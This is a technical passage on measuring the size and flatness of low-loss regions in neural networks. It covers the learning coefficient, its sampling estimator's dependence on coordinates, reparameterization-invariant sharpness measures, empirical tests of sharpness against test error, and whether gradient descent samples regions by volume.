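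*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) proves that the same argument covers a change of coordinates. If the map and its inverse are both smooth, the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant also stays between two positive constants near the best weights. Doubling the first layer of the 784-100-10 ReLU network and halving the second multiplies $c$ by about $10^{23,300}$ and leaves $k$ unchanged. Lau and colleagues stress that $k$ is invariant only because it describes a limit. The volume at any fixed threshold can still change with the coordinates.

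The region must still be bounded, because otherwise a ReLU network's low-loss region has infinite volume at every threshold. The choice of boundary can change the exponent. For the loss $x^2y^4$, the exponent is $1/2$ in a small disc around $(0, 0.5)$ but $1/4$ in a larger disc with the origin inside it.

### Where the invariance ends

The map $y = x^3$ is a one-to-one map from the real numbers onto themselves, but its derivative is zero at $x = 0$, so its inverse is not differentiable at $y = 0$. The region where the loss $x^2$ is at most $\epsilon$ has length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$ in $x$ and $2\epsilon^{3/2}$ in $y$, so the exponent rises from $1/2$ to $3/2$. The exponent changes only if we measure ordinary length in $y$ instead of transforming the density along with the coordinate.

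A more familiar example is describing a hidden unit's 784 incoming weights by their length and direction. If the loss is the square of their length, the volume shrinks as $\epsilon^{392}$ in the original weights but as $\epsilon^{1/2}$ in length and direction. The two descriptions are smoothly equivalent except where the weights are all zero and the unit is switched off. Switched-off units are one of the main sources of singular points in neural networks.

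Lau and colleagues give an example in which the exponent favors the wrong function. Let $f_1$ be a simple function and $f_2$ a random lookup table, and let a model with a single weight between 0 and 1 compute

$$f(x,w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8)\,f_2(x).$$

If $f_2$ is the correct function, the squared error near $w = 0$ is proportional to $w^{16}$, so $k = 1/16$. If $f_1$ is correct, the error near $w = 1$ is roughly quadratic, so $k = 1/2$. Suppose the average squared difference between the two functions is 1 and the threshold is 0.0001. The lookup table $f_2$ then occupies an interval of length 0.56, and the simple function $f_1$ occupies one of length 0.0013. If we use $v = w^8$ as the parameter instead, $k = 1/2$ in both cases.

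Lau and colleagues conclude that $k$ measures how complex a solution is for a particular model, not how complex the task is. They agree with a critic that low learning coefficients alone don't explain why trained networks are simple. They think this example is contrived, since real weights define an algorithm instead of interpolating between two chosen functions. They leave open whether, in neural networks, $k$ measures something that depends less on the model.

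### The exponent under a Jeffreys prior

The Jeffreys density is zero wherever the Fisher matrix is singular, so no positive constant bounds it from below at the points where $k$ is less than $d/2$. Watanabe states that singular models have $k \ge d/2$ with a Jeffreys prior. An earlier paper by Watanabe, *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, proves that if the model can represent the true distribution, then either $k > d/2$, or $k = d/2$ and $m = 1$. For networks with one hidden layer, the second case always holds.

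We can check this for the network $f(x) = a\tanh(bx)$ when the correct output is always zero. Near the origin the loss is proportional to $a^2b^2$, so a uniform density gives $k = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. Expanding $\tanh$ to third order shows that $\sqrt{\det F}$ is proportional to $|a|\,|b|^3$. With this as the density, the rule for products of powers gives $(1+1)/2 = 1$ for $a$ and $(3+1)/2 = 2$ for $b$. The smaller value is $k = 1 = d/2$, and only $a$ reaches it, so $m = 1$.

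The Jeffreys measure cancels the advantage of solutions that occupy more of weight space, as it does with the volumes of KL neighborhoods. Watanabe therefore considers the Jeffreys prior useful for choosing between models but not for generalization. These results do not apply to ReLU networks, which have no Jeffreys prior.

### Free energy and test error

The practical case for $k$ comes from Bayesian statistics, where the negative log evidence is also called the free energy, $F_n$. With $n$ training examples, weights whose excess loss is well above $1/n$ contribute little to the evidence, so the evidence is roughly the likelihood of the best fit times $V_p(1/n)$. Taking the negative logarithm and substituting the volume law gives Watanabe's formula,

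$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + k\ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n + O(1),$$

where $w_0$ is a best setting of the weights and $L_n$ is the training loss. The constant $c$ has disappeared into the last term, which does not grow with $n$.

The formula replaces the parameter penalty $\tfrac{d}{2}\ln n$ with $k\ln n$. For Fan and colleagues' MNIST network, the old penalty far exceeded the code length of the labels under random guessing. The new penalty is smaller than that code length if $k$ is below about 12,600, roughly a ninth of $d/2$.

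The increase in free energy from one more example is the average loss on that example before the model has learned from it. Since $k\ln n$ grows by about $k/n$ with each example, the expected test loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] = L(w_0) + \frac{k}{n} + o\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

A lower learning coefficient therefore guarantees better predictions once there is enough data, which is a stronger result than anyone has proved for Lebesgue volume. But the guarantee applies to predictions averaged over the whole posterior. If we instead choose the single network that best fits the training data, its excess test loss depends on the largest random fluctuation across all the best weights. Watanabe gives this as a reason Bayesian prediction does better than maximum likelihood in singular models.

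The theorem also assumes independent examples, a bounded parameter space and a positive prior at the best weights. It further requires "relatively finite variance", which means that wherever the average excess loss is small, the average squared difference in log probability is small too. This condition holds if the model can represent the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues consider it unclear whether the condition is reasonable for real data. ReLU networks have kinks, so their losses need not be analytic, although the stated conditions are sufficient and not strictly necessary. Whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects is a central open question, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians.

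### The local learning coefficient

The free-energy formula has one $k$ for a whole model and data distribution, so it cannot rank two networks trained on the same data. Lau and colleagues define a local learning coefficient (LLC) by measuring $V(\epsilon)$ only inside a ball around a minimum $w^*$, small enough that no point in it has a lower loss than $w^*$. If $m = 1$, the LLC is the number of extra bits needed to specify a point in the region when we halve an already small threshold $\epsilon$.

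Exact learning coefficients are known for few models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for models with two parameters. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and notes that broadly applicable exact formulas remain largely unknown. The main exception is deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row. Miki Aoyagi found a formula for them in 2024.

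For other networks, researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. If $V(\epsilon)$ is proportional to $\epsilon^k$ and we draw weights with a density proportional to $e^{-n\beta K(w)}$, the average of $n\beta K(w)$ is exactly $k$. Lau and colleagues therefore set $\beta = 1/\ln n$ and use

$$\hat k(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right),$$

where the average is over weights drawn near $w^*$. Their estimates closely matched the theoretical values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. In a ResNet18 image classifier, for which nobody knows the true value, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy.

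*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the LLC to delayed generalization, and *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to networks that solve physical equations. *Patterning* (2026) uses it to determine which algorithm a Bayesian posterior favors when several have equal loss.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, returned to description length. They proved that a sender can transmit a model and then the data with an excess length of $k\ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n$, compared with a code based on the true distribution. Their code gives shorter messages to distributions that occupy more of weight space, which they contrast with the equal treatment that a Jeffreys prior would give. A less formal argument suggests that rounding $d$ weights without raising the loss by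 more than $\epsilon$ takes about

$$\frac{k}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

bits per weight. To test this, they rounded the weights of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by at most 0.5. Over a large part of training, this limit had a nearly perfect linear relationship with the estimated LLC ($R^2 = 0.98$).

That is good evidence that the estimates reflect a real property of the networks, but weaker evidence that they measure the invariant exponent. The LLC rose throughout training, so any quantity that rose steadily would also correlate with it. A loss increase of 0.5 is far from the limit $\epsilon \to 0$. The grid was also evenly spaced in the stored weights, so the test used the same coordinates as the estimator.

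### How the estimator depends on coordinates

The sampler has to stay near $w^*$. Lau and colleagues replace the ball with a penalty on distance, drawing weights with a density proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right).$$

The distance $\|w-w^*\|$ is ordinary Euclidean distance in the given weights. Its effect is easy to calculate when the loss is quadratic. A direction with curvature $h$ should add $1/2$ to the estimate, but with the penalty it adds

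$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}.$$

With 60,000 examples, $n\beta$ is about 5,450. If $\gamma = 1$, a direction with curvature 0.001 adds 0.42 to the estimate. Multiplying the weight by 10 and compensating elsewhere to keep the function the same divides the curvature by 100. The direction then adds only 0.03, although the true exponent has not changed. The estimator in effect counts the directions whose curvature is well above $\gamma/(n\beta)$, and rescaling can move directions across that threshold.

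Lau and colleagues describe one of their experiments as verifying invariance under rescaling, and the error is small when all the relevant curvatures are far above the threshold. For the general case, they only conjecture that the penalized version has the correct exponent, under conditions on $\gamma$ that they leave for future work. They recommend a $\gamma$ between 1 and 10. A large $\gamma$ can outweigh the loss, while a small one can let the sampler drift to a point with lower loss than $w^*$, which can make the estimate negative.

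The sampling method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), also depends on the coordinates, because it adds equally strong noise to every weight. With infinitely small steps and unlimited time, a correctly adjusted sampler would reach the same distribution whatever noise it used. In practice, steps that are too small lead to underestimates, and steps that are too large lead to overestimates or numerical failure.

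*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested five samplers on deep linear networks with known LLCs. The most reliable, a version of SGLD that adapts each weight's step to the size of its recent gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical minima but underestimated the LLC at the most singular ones, while the adaptive version overestimated it at typical minima. Because these errors depend on the geometry being measured, differences between two networks' estimates can come partly from the sampler. In a small language model, plain SGLD sometimes gave plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious warning sign.

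No theorem yet explains why these samplers work as well as they do. The usual convergence guarantees assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with at least two layers violate this assumption. They also note that a Gaussian penalty, unlike a ball, does not confine the sampler to a bounded region, so Watanabe's theorem does not cover the estimates either. Researchers still don't know what determines the region a sampler effectively explores.

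### Finite thresholds and the prefactor

Even exact values of $k$ might not determine which of two regions is larger. Suppose one region has $k = 1{,}000$ and another has $k = 1{,}010$ but a prefactor $c$ that is $10^{334}$ times as large. In the 784-100-10 network, a 1% change in layer scale produces a factor that large. If the volume law is exact, the first region is larger only at thresholds below about $10^{-33}$. With $n$ training examples, a Bayesian posterior reaches thresholds of about $1/n$, so $k$ would determine which region is larger only with more than $10^{33}$ examples. With any realistic amount of data, $c$ determines which is larger, and $c$ depends on the measure.

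The limit can also hide differences that matter in practice. The loss $x^2 + 10^{-8}y^2$ has $k = 1$, the same as $x^2+y^2$, because both are quadratic in two directions. But at a threshold of 0.0001, $y$ can take any value between −1 and 1, and the low-loss area is 0.04, compared with 0.0003 for $x^2+y^2$. The area shrinks as $\epsilon^{1/2}$ at thresholds above $10^{-8}$, and the exponent of 1 applies only below that.

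Scherlis and Belrose measure volume itself partly because they want to compare networks across the full range of finite thresholds, including networks in unrelated parts of weight space. The volumes they measured grew with a slope close to half the number of weights. If all networks of a given size have that slope, the exponent cannot distinguish them, and their volumes can differ only in $c$.

A defender of the LLC can reply that the estimator never takes the limit. With 60,000 examples and an estimate of 1,000, the sampled weights have an average excess loss of about 0.18. The estimate therefore reflects the slope

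$$\frac{d\ln V}{d\ln \epsilon}$$

around that threshold, which may be more relevant to a real network than the slope at zero. This slope keeps part of the invariance. Multiplying the volume by a constant does not change it, so rescaling whole ReLU layers leaves it exactly the same at every threshold, provided that we rescale the boundary of the region too. A coordinate change whose determinant varies across the region can alter it.

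Knowing the slope at every threshold determines the volume only up to a constant factor. Scherlis and Belrose suggest combining a sequence of Langevin runs to recover the volume itself, which would be slower than their method but possibly more accurate. Recovering the volume would again require choosing a measure.

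## Whether invariance makes a measure better at predicting test error

Invariance might settle the choice of measure. Rescaling a ReLU network doesn't change its test error, so a quantity that does change under rescaling seems likely to predict test error poorly. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on sharpness, meaning how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights, because computing it takes much less work than computing volume.

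### Every metric passes the test

Kristiadi and colleagues showed that invariance under reparameterization is easy to get. They use a metric, a positive definite matrix $G(w)$ that gives each small step $\delta$ the squared length $\delta^\top G\,\delta$. If the new coordinates have Jacobian $J$, the Hessian at a minimum and the metric change in the same way:

$$\hat H = J^{-\top} H J^{-1}, \qquad \hat G = J^{-\top} G J^{-1}.$$

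Therefore

$$\hat G^{-1}\hat H = J\,(G^{-1}H)\,J^{-1},$$

and $J$ and $J^{-1}$ cancel in the determinant, so $\det(G^{-1}H)$ is the same in all coordinates. So are the trace and the eigenvalues. The volume that belongs to the metric, $\int\sqrt{\det G}\,dw$, is invariant too, and Jeffreys volume is the special case in which $G$ is the Fisher information.

Invariance holds for any metric $G$, even the identity matrix, as long as we transform $G$ along with the coordinates rather than use a new identity matrix in the new coordinates. Recomputing the Fisher information in the new coordinates gives the transformed matrix automatically, but Kristiadi and colleagues point out that other metrics also have this property. They conclude that invariance should not be the deciding factor in choosing a metric.

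Suppose a model with one weight has two minima, at $w = 1$ with curvature 4 and at $w = 10$ with curvature 1. With $G = 1$, their sharpness is 4 and 1. With $G = 1/w^2$, it is 4 and 100. Both pairs stay the same in every coordinate system, but they rank the minima in opposite orders. A claim about flatness meant to hold in all coordinates has to use an invariant quantity, but invariance gives no reason to prefer one ranking over the other.

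The choice of metric also matters for real optimizers. Adam's running averages of squared gradients define a metric. When Kristiadi and colleagues used it to measure the Hessian trace, Adam's minima were much sharper than SGD's.

Invariance under symmetries is a stricter requirement. For $w$ and its rescaled copy $T(w)$ to get the same score, the metric at $T(w)$ has to be the transformed version of the metric at $w$, which rules out the identity matrix for ReLU networks. Many metrics still qualify, because multiplying a qualifying metric $G$ by a positive number that depends only on the network's function gives another one. This divides the trace of $G^{-1}H$ by that number, so we can choose the numbers to put any finite list of networks with different functions in any order of sharpness. Such a metric would be contrived, but invariance doesn't rule it out, so rejecting it requires an argument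 about generalization.

### How invariant measures choose their units

Most proposals measure a step in each weight relative to the size of some group of weights.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, derived their unit from a PAC-Bayes bound. They give each layer its own Gaussian prior, whose width they can adjust after training at little cost to the bound. A wider distribution $Q$ raises the training loss but lowers the KL divergence from the prior. With the best width for each layer, the part of the bound that depends on the network is proportional to

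$$\sum_l \sqrt{\|W_l\|^2\,H_l},$$

where $\|W_l\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights in layer $l$ and $H_l$ is the sum of the curvatures along them. Multiplying a layer by $a$ multiplies the first factor by $a^2$ and divides the second by $a^2$. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, similarly multiply a layer's squared norm by its largest curvature or by its Hessian trace.

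Neither correction makes the measure invariant to rescaling a single hidden unit. Suppose a layer has two weights, each equal to 1 and feeding a different ReLU unit, and the curvature along each is 1. The squared norm times the trace is $2 \times 2 = 4$. If we multiply the first weight by 10 and divide that unit's outgoing weight by 10, the function stays the same, but the squared norm becomes 101 and the trace 1.01, so the product rises to about 102. Both groups noticed this and proposed finer versions. Tsuzuku and colleagues use a separate factor for each row and column of a weight matrix, and Petzka and colleagues combine each unit's incoming weights with the curvatures along those weights. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) builds a similar unit-by-unit invariance into a measure for convolutional networks.

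Adaptive sharpness goes further and measures every step as a fraction of the weight itself. For small random steps of relative size $\rho$, the expected rise in loss is about

$$\frac{\rho^2}{2}\sum_i w_i^2\,H_{ii}.$$

This amounts to using the metric with $1/w_i^2$ on its diagonal. Its volume density is $\prod_i 1/|w_i|$, the same density that came from counting floating-point settings. In the two-weight model, the Hessian trace at $(b, 1/b)$ was 2 for $b = 1$ and about 100 for $b = 10$, but the sum $\sum_i w_i^2H_{ii}$ is 2 at every $b$.

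Fisher information can be used to measure parameter changes by how much they change a network's predictions. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) describes a 2022 measure of this kind, by Jang and colleagues, as invariant under both reparameterization and the rescaling of ReLU networks. Most networks have singular Fisher matrices, which such measures have to handle.

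| Measure | Unit for a step | Rescaling a layer | Rescaling one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | The same for every weight | Changes it | Changes it |
| Tsuzuku and colleagues, by layer | Size of the layer | No effect | Changes it |
| Petzka and colleagues, by layer | Size of the layer | No effect | Changes it |
| Tsuzuku and colleagues, by row and column | One factor per row and column | No effect | No effect |
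| Petzka and colleagues, by unit | Weights into the unit | No effect | No effect |
| Adaptive sharpness | Size of the weight | No effect | No effect |
| Jang and colleagues | Change in predictions | No effect | No effect |

Networks can also have symmetries other than rescaling. A transformer's attention layers compare inputs through the product $W_QW_K^\top$ of two weight matrices. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $W_Q$ by $W_QA$ and $W_K$ by $W_KA^{-\top}$ leaves the product the same. If $A$ is a rotation, adaptive sharpness does not correct for the resulting change in the individual weights. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) refers to recent work arguing that a meaningful sharpness measure for transformers has to treat all such equivalent weight settings as a single point.

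### Early results

The first experiments suggested that invariance helps. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different proportions of random labels and compared sharpness with the generalization gap, the difference between performance on training and test data. The correlation was 0.71 for the Hessian trace and 0.91 for their row-and-column measure.

Petzka and colleagues trained a small convolutional network 144 times on CIFAR-10, nine times for each combination of four initialization schemes and four batch sizes. Their trace-based measure, computed for the last hidden layer, had a correlation of 0.91 with the generalization gap. They then rescaled the layers of every network by random factors between 5 and 25. This left their measure unchanged, but measures based on the Hessian alone then correlated only very weakly with the gap.

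The second experiment confirms that differences in scale can hide a real relationship. But training doesn't rescale layers by random factors of up to 25, and networks trained on random labels are as easy to tell apart as poisoned ones, so neither experiment provides much evidence about the networks people would have to choose between in practice.

### Tests on larger models

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, looked at more realistic choices. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, and computed sharpness on the same training points. They mainly used worst-case adaptive sharpness, the largest rise in loss when each weight can change by at most a small fraction of its size. If flat networks generalize better, this sharpness should correlate positively with test error.

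| Networks | What differed between them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Data augmentation, weight decay, dropout and similar settings | Correlation with test error close to zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image-and-text model, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, training length and other settings | No useful prediction on ImageNet; negative correlation on altered or unusual images |
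| 50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | Random seed only | No correlation above 0.04 |
| 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, augmentation, sharpness-aware training | Strong correlation for ResNets only within groups with the same augmentation |

The differences in performance were large enough to detect. Test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2% among the ImageNet transformers, and from about 45% to 95% among the BERT copies on one set of unusual sentence pairs.

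Adaptive sharpness still changes if we multiply a classifier's final scores by a positive constant, which changes its confidence but not its predicted labels. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore repeated the measurements after dividing the scores by their standard deviation. On ImageNet, this version clearly separated the networks trained with dropout or a related method from the rest, but their test errors didn't differ correspondingly.

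The ImageNet networks had not reached near-zero training error, so the slope of the loss could have affected their sharpness as much as its curvature did. To avoid this, the CIFAR-10 experiment included only networks with at most 1% training error. The relationship between sharpness and test error was still unreliable. For all the ResNets together, Andriushchenko and colleagues report correlations of 0.30 and −0.36 for different versions of the measure. For the transformers, the correlation without score normalization was −0.68, and networks whose sharpness differed by a factor of ten could have the same test error.

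Networks trained with higher learning rates were flatter, which may explain some of the earlier successes in predicting test error from sharpness. A high learning rate often helps when training a ResNet from scratch, so flatness and low test error go together. When fine-tuning CLIP, a high rate damages features that the model learned from a much larger dataset, and the flatter networks do worse on unusual images.

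These results are more direct evidence against invariant sharpness than against invariant volume, because worst-case sharpness depends mostly on the steepest directions, while volume depends on the product of the widths in all directions. Nobody has run a comparison of this size with an invariant volume.

### Invariant measures that disagree

Andriushchenko and colleagues also studied a model in which the calculation is exact. It predicts a number from inputs $x_i$ as $\sum_i u_iv_ix_i$, so its function depends only on the products $\beta_i = u_iv_i$. Multiplying $u_i$ by a constant and dividing $v_i$ by it changes nothing. Under a simplifying assumption about the data, the sharpness depends on the unit for each step and on whether we take the average or the worst case:

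- With units of $\sqrt{|u_i/v_i|}$ for $u_i$ and $\sqrt{|v_i/u_i|}$ for $v_i$, average sharpness is proportional to $\sum_i|\beta_i|$.
- With the same units, worst-case sharpness is proportional to the largest $|\beta_i|$.
- With the size of each weight as its unit, average sharpness is proportional to $\sum_i\beta_i^2$.

All three measures are invariant, but they compare coefficients differently. For $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, the first measure gives 1 and 2, the second gives 1 and 0.5, and the third gives 1 for both. The first suits a task in which only a few inputs matter, and the second suits one in which many inputs matter about equally. We can't tell from invariance which kind of task we have.

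Invariance did help when the measure suited the task. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 of these models, each with 200 coefficients, 90% of which were zero in the true rule. The first measure had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, making it a better predictor than the ordinary Hessian trace. Worst-case sharpness in the same units could correlate with test loss in the opposite direction.

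### Recent comparisons on the same networks

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, used relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, which measures the length of the weight vector using Fisher information. Neither changes when whole layers are rescaled. They left out the measure by Jang and colleagues because it was not feasible to compute for networks of this size.

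They compared ordinary training with training that used weight decay, data augmentation or sharpness-aware minimization. Adding these methods often led to sharper minima, yet the networks generalized better and were more robust to corrupted images. Flatness correlated strongly with a small generalization gap among networks trained without these methods, but not among networks trained with both augmentation and sharpness-aware minimization. As with the ResNets of Andriushchenko and colleagues, a relationship within one group of networks can disappear or reverse when the training method changes.

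Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, report a better result for sharpness. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with many settings and tested them on clean and corrupted images. Sharpness measures mostly stayed positively correlated with the generalization gap on both. They then used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 sets, without looking at the corrupted images. They scored each choice from 0, for the network with the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images, to 1, for the network with the largest.

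| Basis for choosing | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness adjusted for weight magnitude | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 |
| Sensitivity of the loss to the input | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 |
| Sharpness without the adjustment | 0.144 | 0.097–0.196 |
| Accuracy on held-out clean images | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 |

Sharpness was clearly useful here, but adjusting it for the size of the weights made almost no difference. The task was also specific to the gap between training and test accuracy. That gap can be small because training accuracy is low, so a network chosen for its small gap is not necessarily the most accurate one. For one architecture, many measures did no better than chance at ranking networks that differed only in learning rate.

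### Fragile measures and a function-space bound

A measure can also fail by changing while test error stays the same. Zhang and Louis looked for such failures in the path norm, which multiplies the squared weights along each path from an input to an output, adds up the products and takes the square root. Rescaling a ReLU unit multiplies one weight on a path and divides the next by the same factor, so it doesn't change the path norm.

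ResNet-50 was trained on between 100 and 50,000 small images of clothing (FashionMNIST). With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near $10^5$ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and both fell and rose. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started between $10^5$ and $10^6$ and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error curves were nearly the same in all three cases.

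Zhang and Louis also measured this instability across two datasets, three architectures and many training settings. For pairs of networks with test errors within one percentage point, the path norm typically differed by a factor of 2.9, and the ordinary weight norm, which isn't invariant, by a factor of 2.4.

Part of the explanation may be that the path norm has the wrong invariance for these networks. ResNet-50 uses batch normalization, so a layer's weights can grow without changing the network's function, even if the next layer's weights stay the same. Zhang and Louis proved that if a network's function does not depend on the overall scale of its weights, an ordinary training run can be matched by one whose learning rate grows exponentially. After $t$ steps, the weights in the second run are $\alpha^{-t}$ times as large as in the first, for a chosen $\alpha$ slightly below 1, but both networks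 compute the same function at every step. With $\alpha = 0.9998$, the weights are about 22,000 times as large after 50,000 steps. In experiments on handwritten digits using this idea, the path norm rose by many orders of magnitude while test error hardly changed.

Zhang and Louis accept that a good measure should respond to the optimizer when the choice of optimizer affects predictions, since different optimizers can find different functions. If neither the predictions nor the test error changes, they see no reason for the measure to change.

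The bound based on $P(U)$, the probability that a random network fits the training data, did much better in their tests. It rose as they added wrong labels, and it ranked handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 in the correct order of difficulty. A widely used PAC-Bayes measure based on weights gave nearly the same values for all three datasets. When they shuffled the pixels of every digit image in the same way, which makes no difference to a fully connected network, the bound (14.2%) and the test error (about 3%) did not change. When they shuffled each image independently at random, which destroys the information in the images, the bound rose to 53.2% and the test error to about 49%.

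Zhang and Louis acknowledge that the bound leaves out feature learning and applies to a function drawn at random from a Bayesian posterior, not to the trained network. They also used two-class versions of the datasets. The bound is stable when the optimizer and most training settings change because it ignores them by construction. The number of parameters is just as stable, yet few people consider it a good measure of complexity.

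The bound doesn't help compare basins, because $P(U)$ is the same for every network that fits the training set. $P(f)$ does differ between these networks, and it tracked test error well in the earlier image experiments, but it describes a function rather than the region around one setting of the weights.

### What a fair comparison of two volumes requires

Since invariance can't choose the measure, anyone who reports that one low-loss region is larger than another has to say how they measured both.

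The two networks should have the same architecture. If one has 100 more weights than the other, measuring lengths in units of 0.1 instead of 1 multiplies the ratio of their volumes by $10^{100}$. The weights should also be in the same coordinates, and the same density over weight space should apply to both regions. This rules out taking units from each trained network, as filter normalization and adaptive sharpness do.

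The loss threshold needs more care than it usually gets. Suppose two networks with 100,000 weights have equal curvatures, but one has a training loss of 0.001 and the other 0.05. If both regions end where the loss reaches 0.1, the loss can rise almost twice as far in the first region as in the second. When the loss is quadratic, volume grows as the 50,000th power of this allowed rise, so the first region is about $10^{14,800}$ times as large just because the first network was trained for longer. One can avoid this by allowing the same rise above each minimum, or by comparing networks with equal training loss. The loss should also be computed on the same examples for both networks.

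Symmetric copies can be discrete, from reordering hidden units, or continuous, from rescaling each unit, and *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) writes out both kinds. Most networks with the same architecture have the same number of distinct reorderings, so this number cancels when we compare volumes. But if ten hidden units are identical, swapping them gives the same point in weight space, and the network has about 3.6 million times fewer distinct copies. Rescaled copies form a continuous family, so we have to either add them up under a prior or choose a representative. A natural choice is the copy in which each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. This gives a definite answer, but a different rule could give another.

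The last check is to rescale some layers and some individual units of each network, along with any weights whose scale a normalization layer removes, and repeat the whole measurement. If the method is supposed to be invariant, the rescaled copies should get the same score as the original. This also tests the estimator, which may depend on coordinates even when the quantity it estimates does not. If the scores differ, their spread under realistic rescalings shows how large a gap between two networks could come from weight scale alone.

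## Whether training finds regions in proportion to their volume

The size of a region can explain why networks generalize only if training is more likely to end in large regions than in small ones. Scherlis and Belrose make this condition exact. Let $A$ and $B$ be two regions with low training loss, let $P(A)$ be the probability that training ends in $A$, and let $\mu_0$ be the distribution used for initialization. Then

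$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \log\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)} + \log\frac{P(A)/\mu_0(A)}{P(B)/\mu_0(B)}.$$

The first term on the right compares the regions' prior masses. The second compares how often training ends in each region per unit of prior mass. The equation holds for any training method. The strong volume hypothesis is that the second term is zero whenever the two regions have the same loss, which would mean that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. They endorse a weaker version, in which the first term is larger than the second.

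The weaker version can hold even when the terms cancel almost completely. Suppose $A$ has $10^{10}$ times the prior mass of $B$, but training ends in $A$ only nine times as often. The weaker version is true because training is more likely to end in the larger region, but volume is a poor predictor of how much more likely.

The left side of the equation doesn't depend on any measure. If we replace $\mu_0$ with Lebesgue volume, the two terms on the right change by equal and opposite amounts. So training can sample in proportion to one measure and not to another. The distribution of training outcomes is itself a measure that always fits perfectly, but using it would explain nothing, so the measure has to be chosen without using the results of training.

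### Why gradient descent depends on coordinates

Storing a weight as its logarithm changes the path of gradient descent, and so does rescaling the weights by a symmetry of the network. For example, multiplying the first layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves its function unchanged, but makes each first-layer weight ten times as large and the slope of the loss along it a tenth as steep. Relative to its size, the first layer therefore changes a hundredth as much in one step of gradient descent, and the second layer changes a hundred times as much. After that step, the original and rescaled networks compute different functions.

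Natural gradient descent removes most of this dependence. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, so very small steps change the predictions the same way in any coordinates. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that it would generalize badly, because a method that moves through functions instead of weights benefits less from the large share of weight space that simple functions fill. They suggest that this could also explain why Adam, which they regard as a rough approximation to natural gradient descent, often generalizes worse than SGD. Their conjecture resembles the objection that a Jeffreys measure discards the preference for simple functions.

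### Density inside one region

Even when the loss is a simple bowl, gradient descent does not sample from the posterior. Scherlis and Belrose show this for a quadratic loss with Hessian $H$. If the starting weights have a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction and training follows the gradient without noise for a time $t$, the log density of the weights is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^\top e^{2Ht}\,w.$$

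In a posterior, the log density would depend on the curvatures themselves, not on their exponentials. For two weights with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(x^2+10y^2)$, the standard deviation after training for time 0.5 is 0.61 for $x$ and 0.0067 for $y$, a ratio of 90. By time 1 the ratio is about 8,100. In a posterior with the same normal prior, the ratio never exceeds $\sqrt{10}$ (about 3.2), however much data there is. The low-loss region is an ellipse about three times as long as it is wide, and the trained networks lie in a narrow strip along its long axis.

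Langevin dynamics has equally strong noise in every direction, and would eventually produce a distribution that matches the region's shape, with a variance proportional to $1/h$ in a direction with curvature $h$. But SGD's noise is stronger in directions with higher curvature. If its strength is proportional to $h$, the variance is the same in every direction, and the density is round even though the region is not. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) uses this kind of analysis to choose SGD's settings so that its long-run distribution approximates a posterior.

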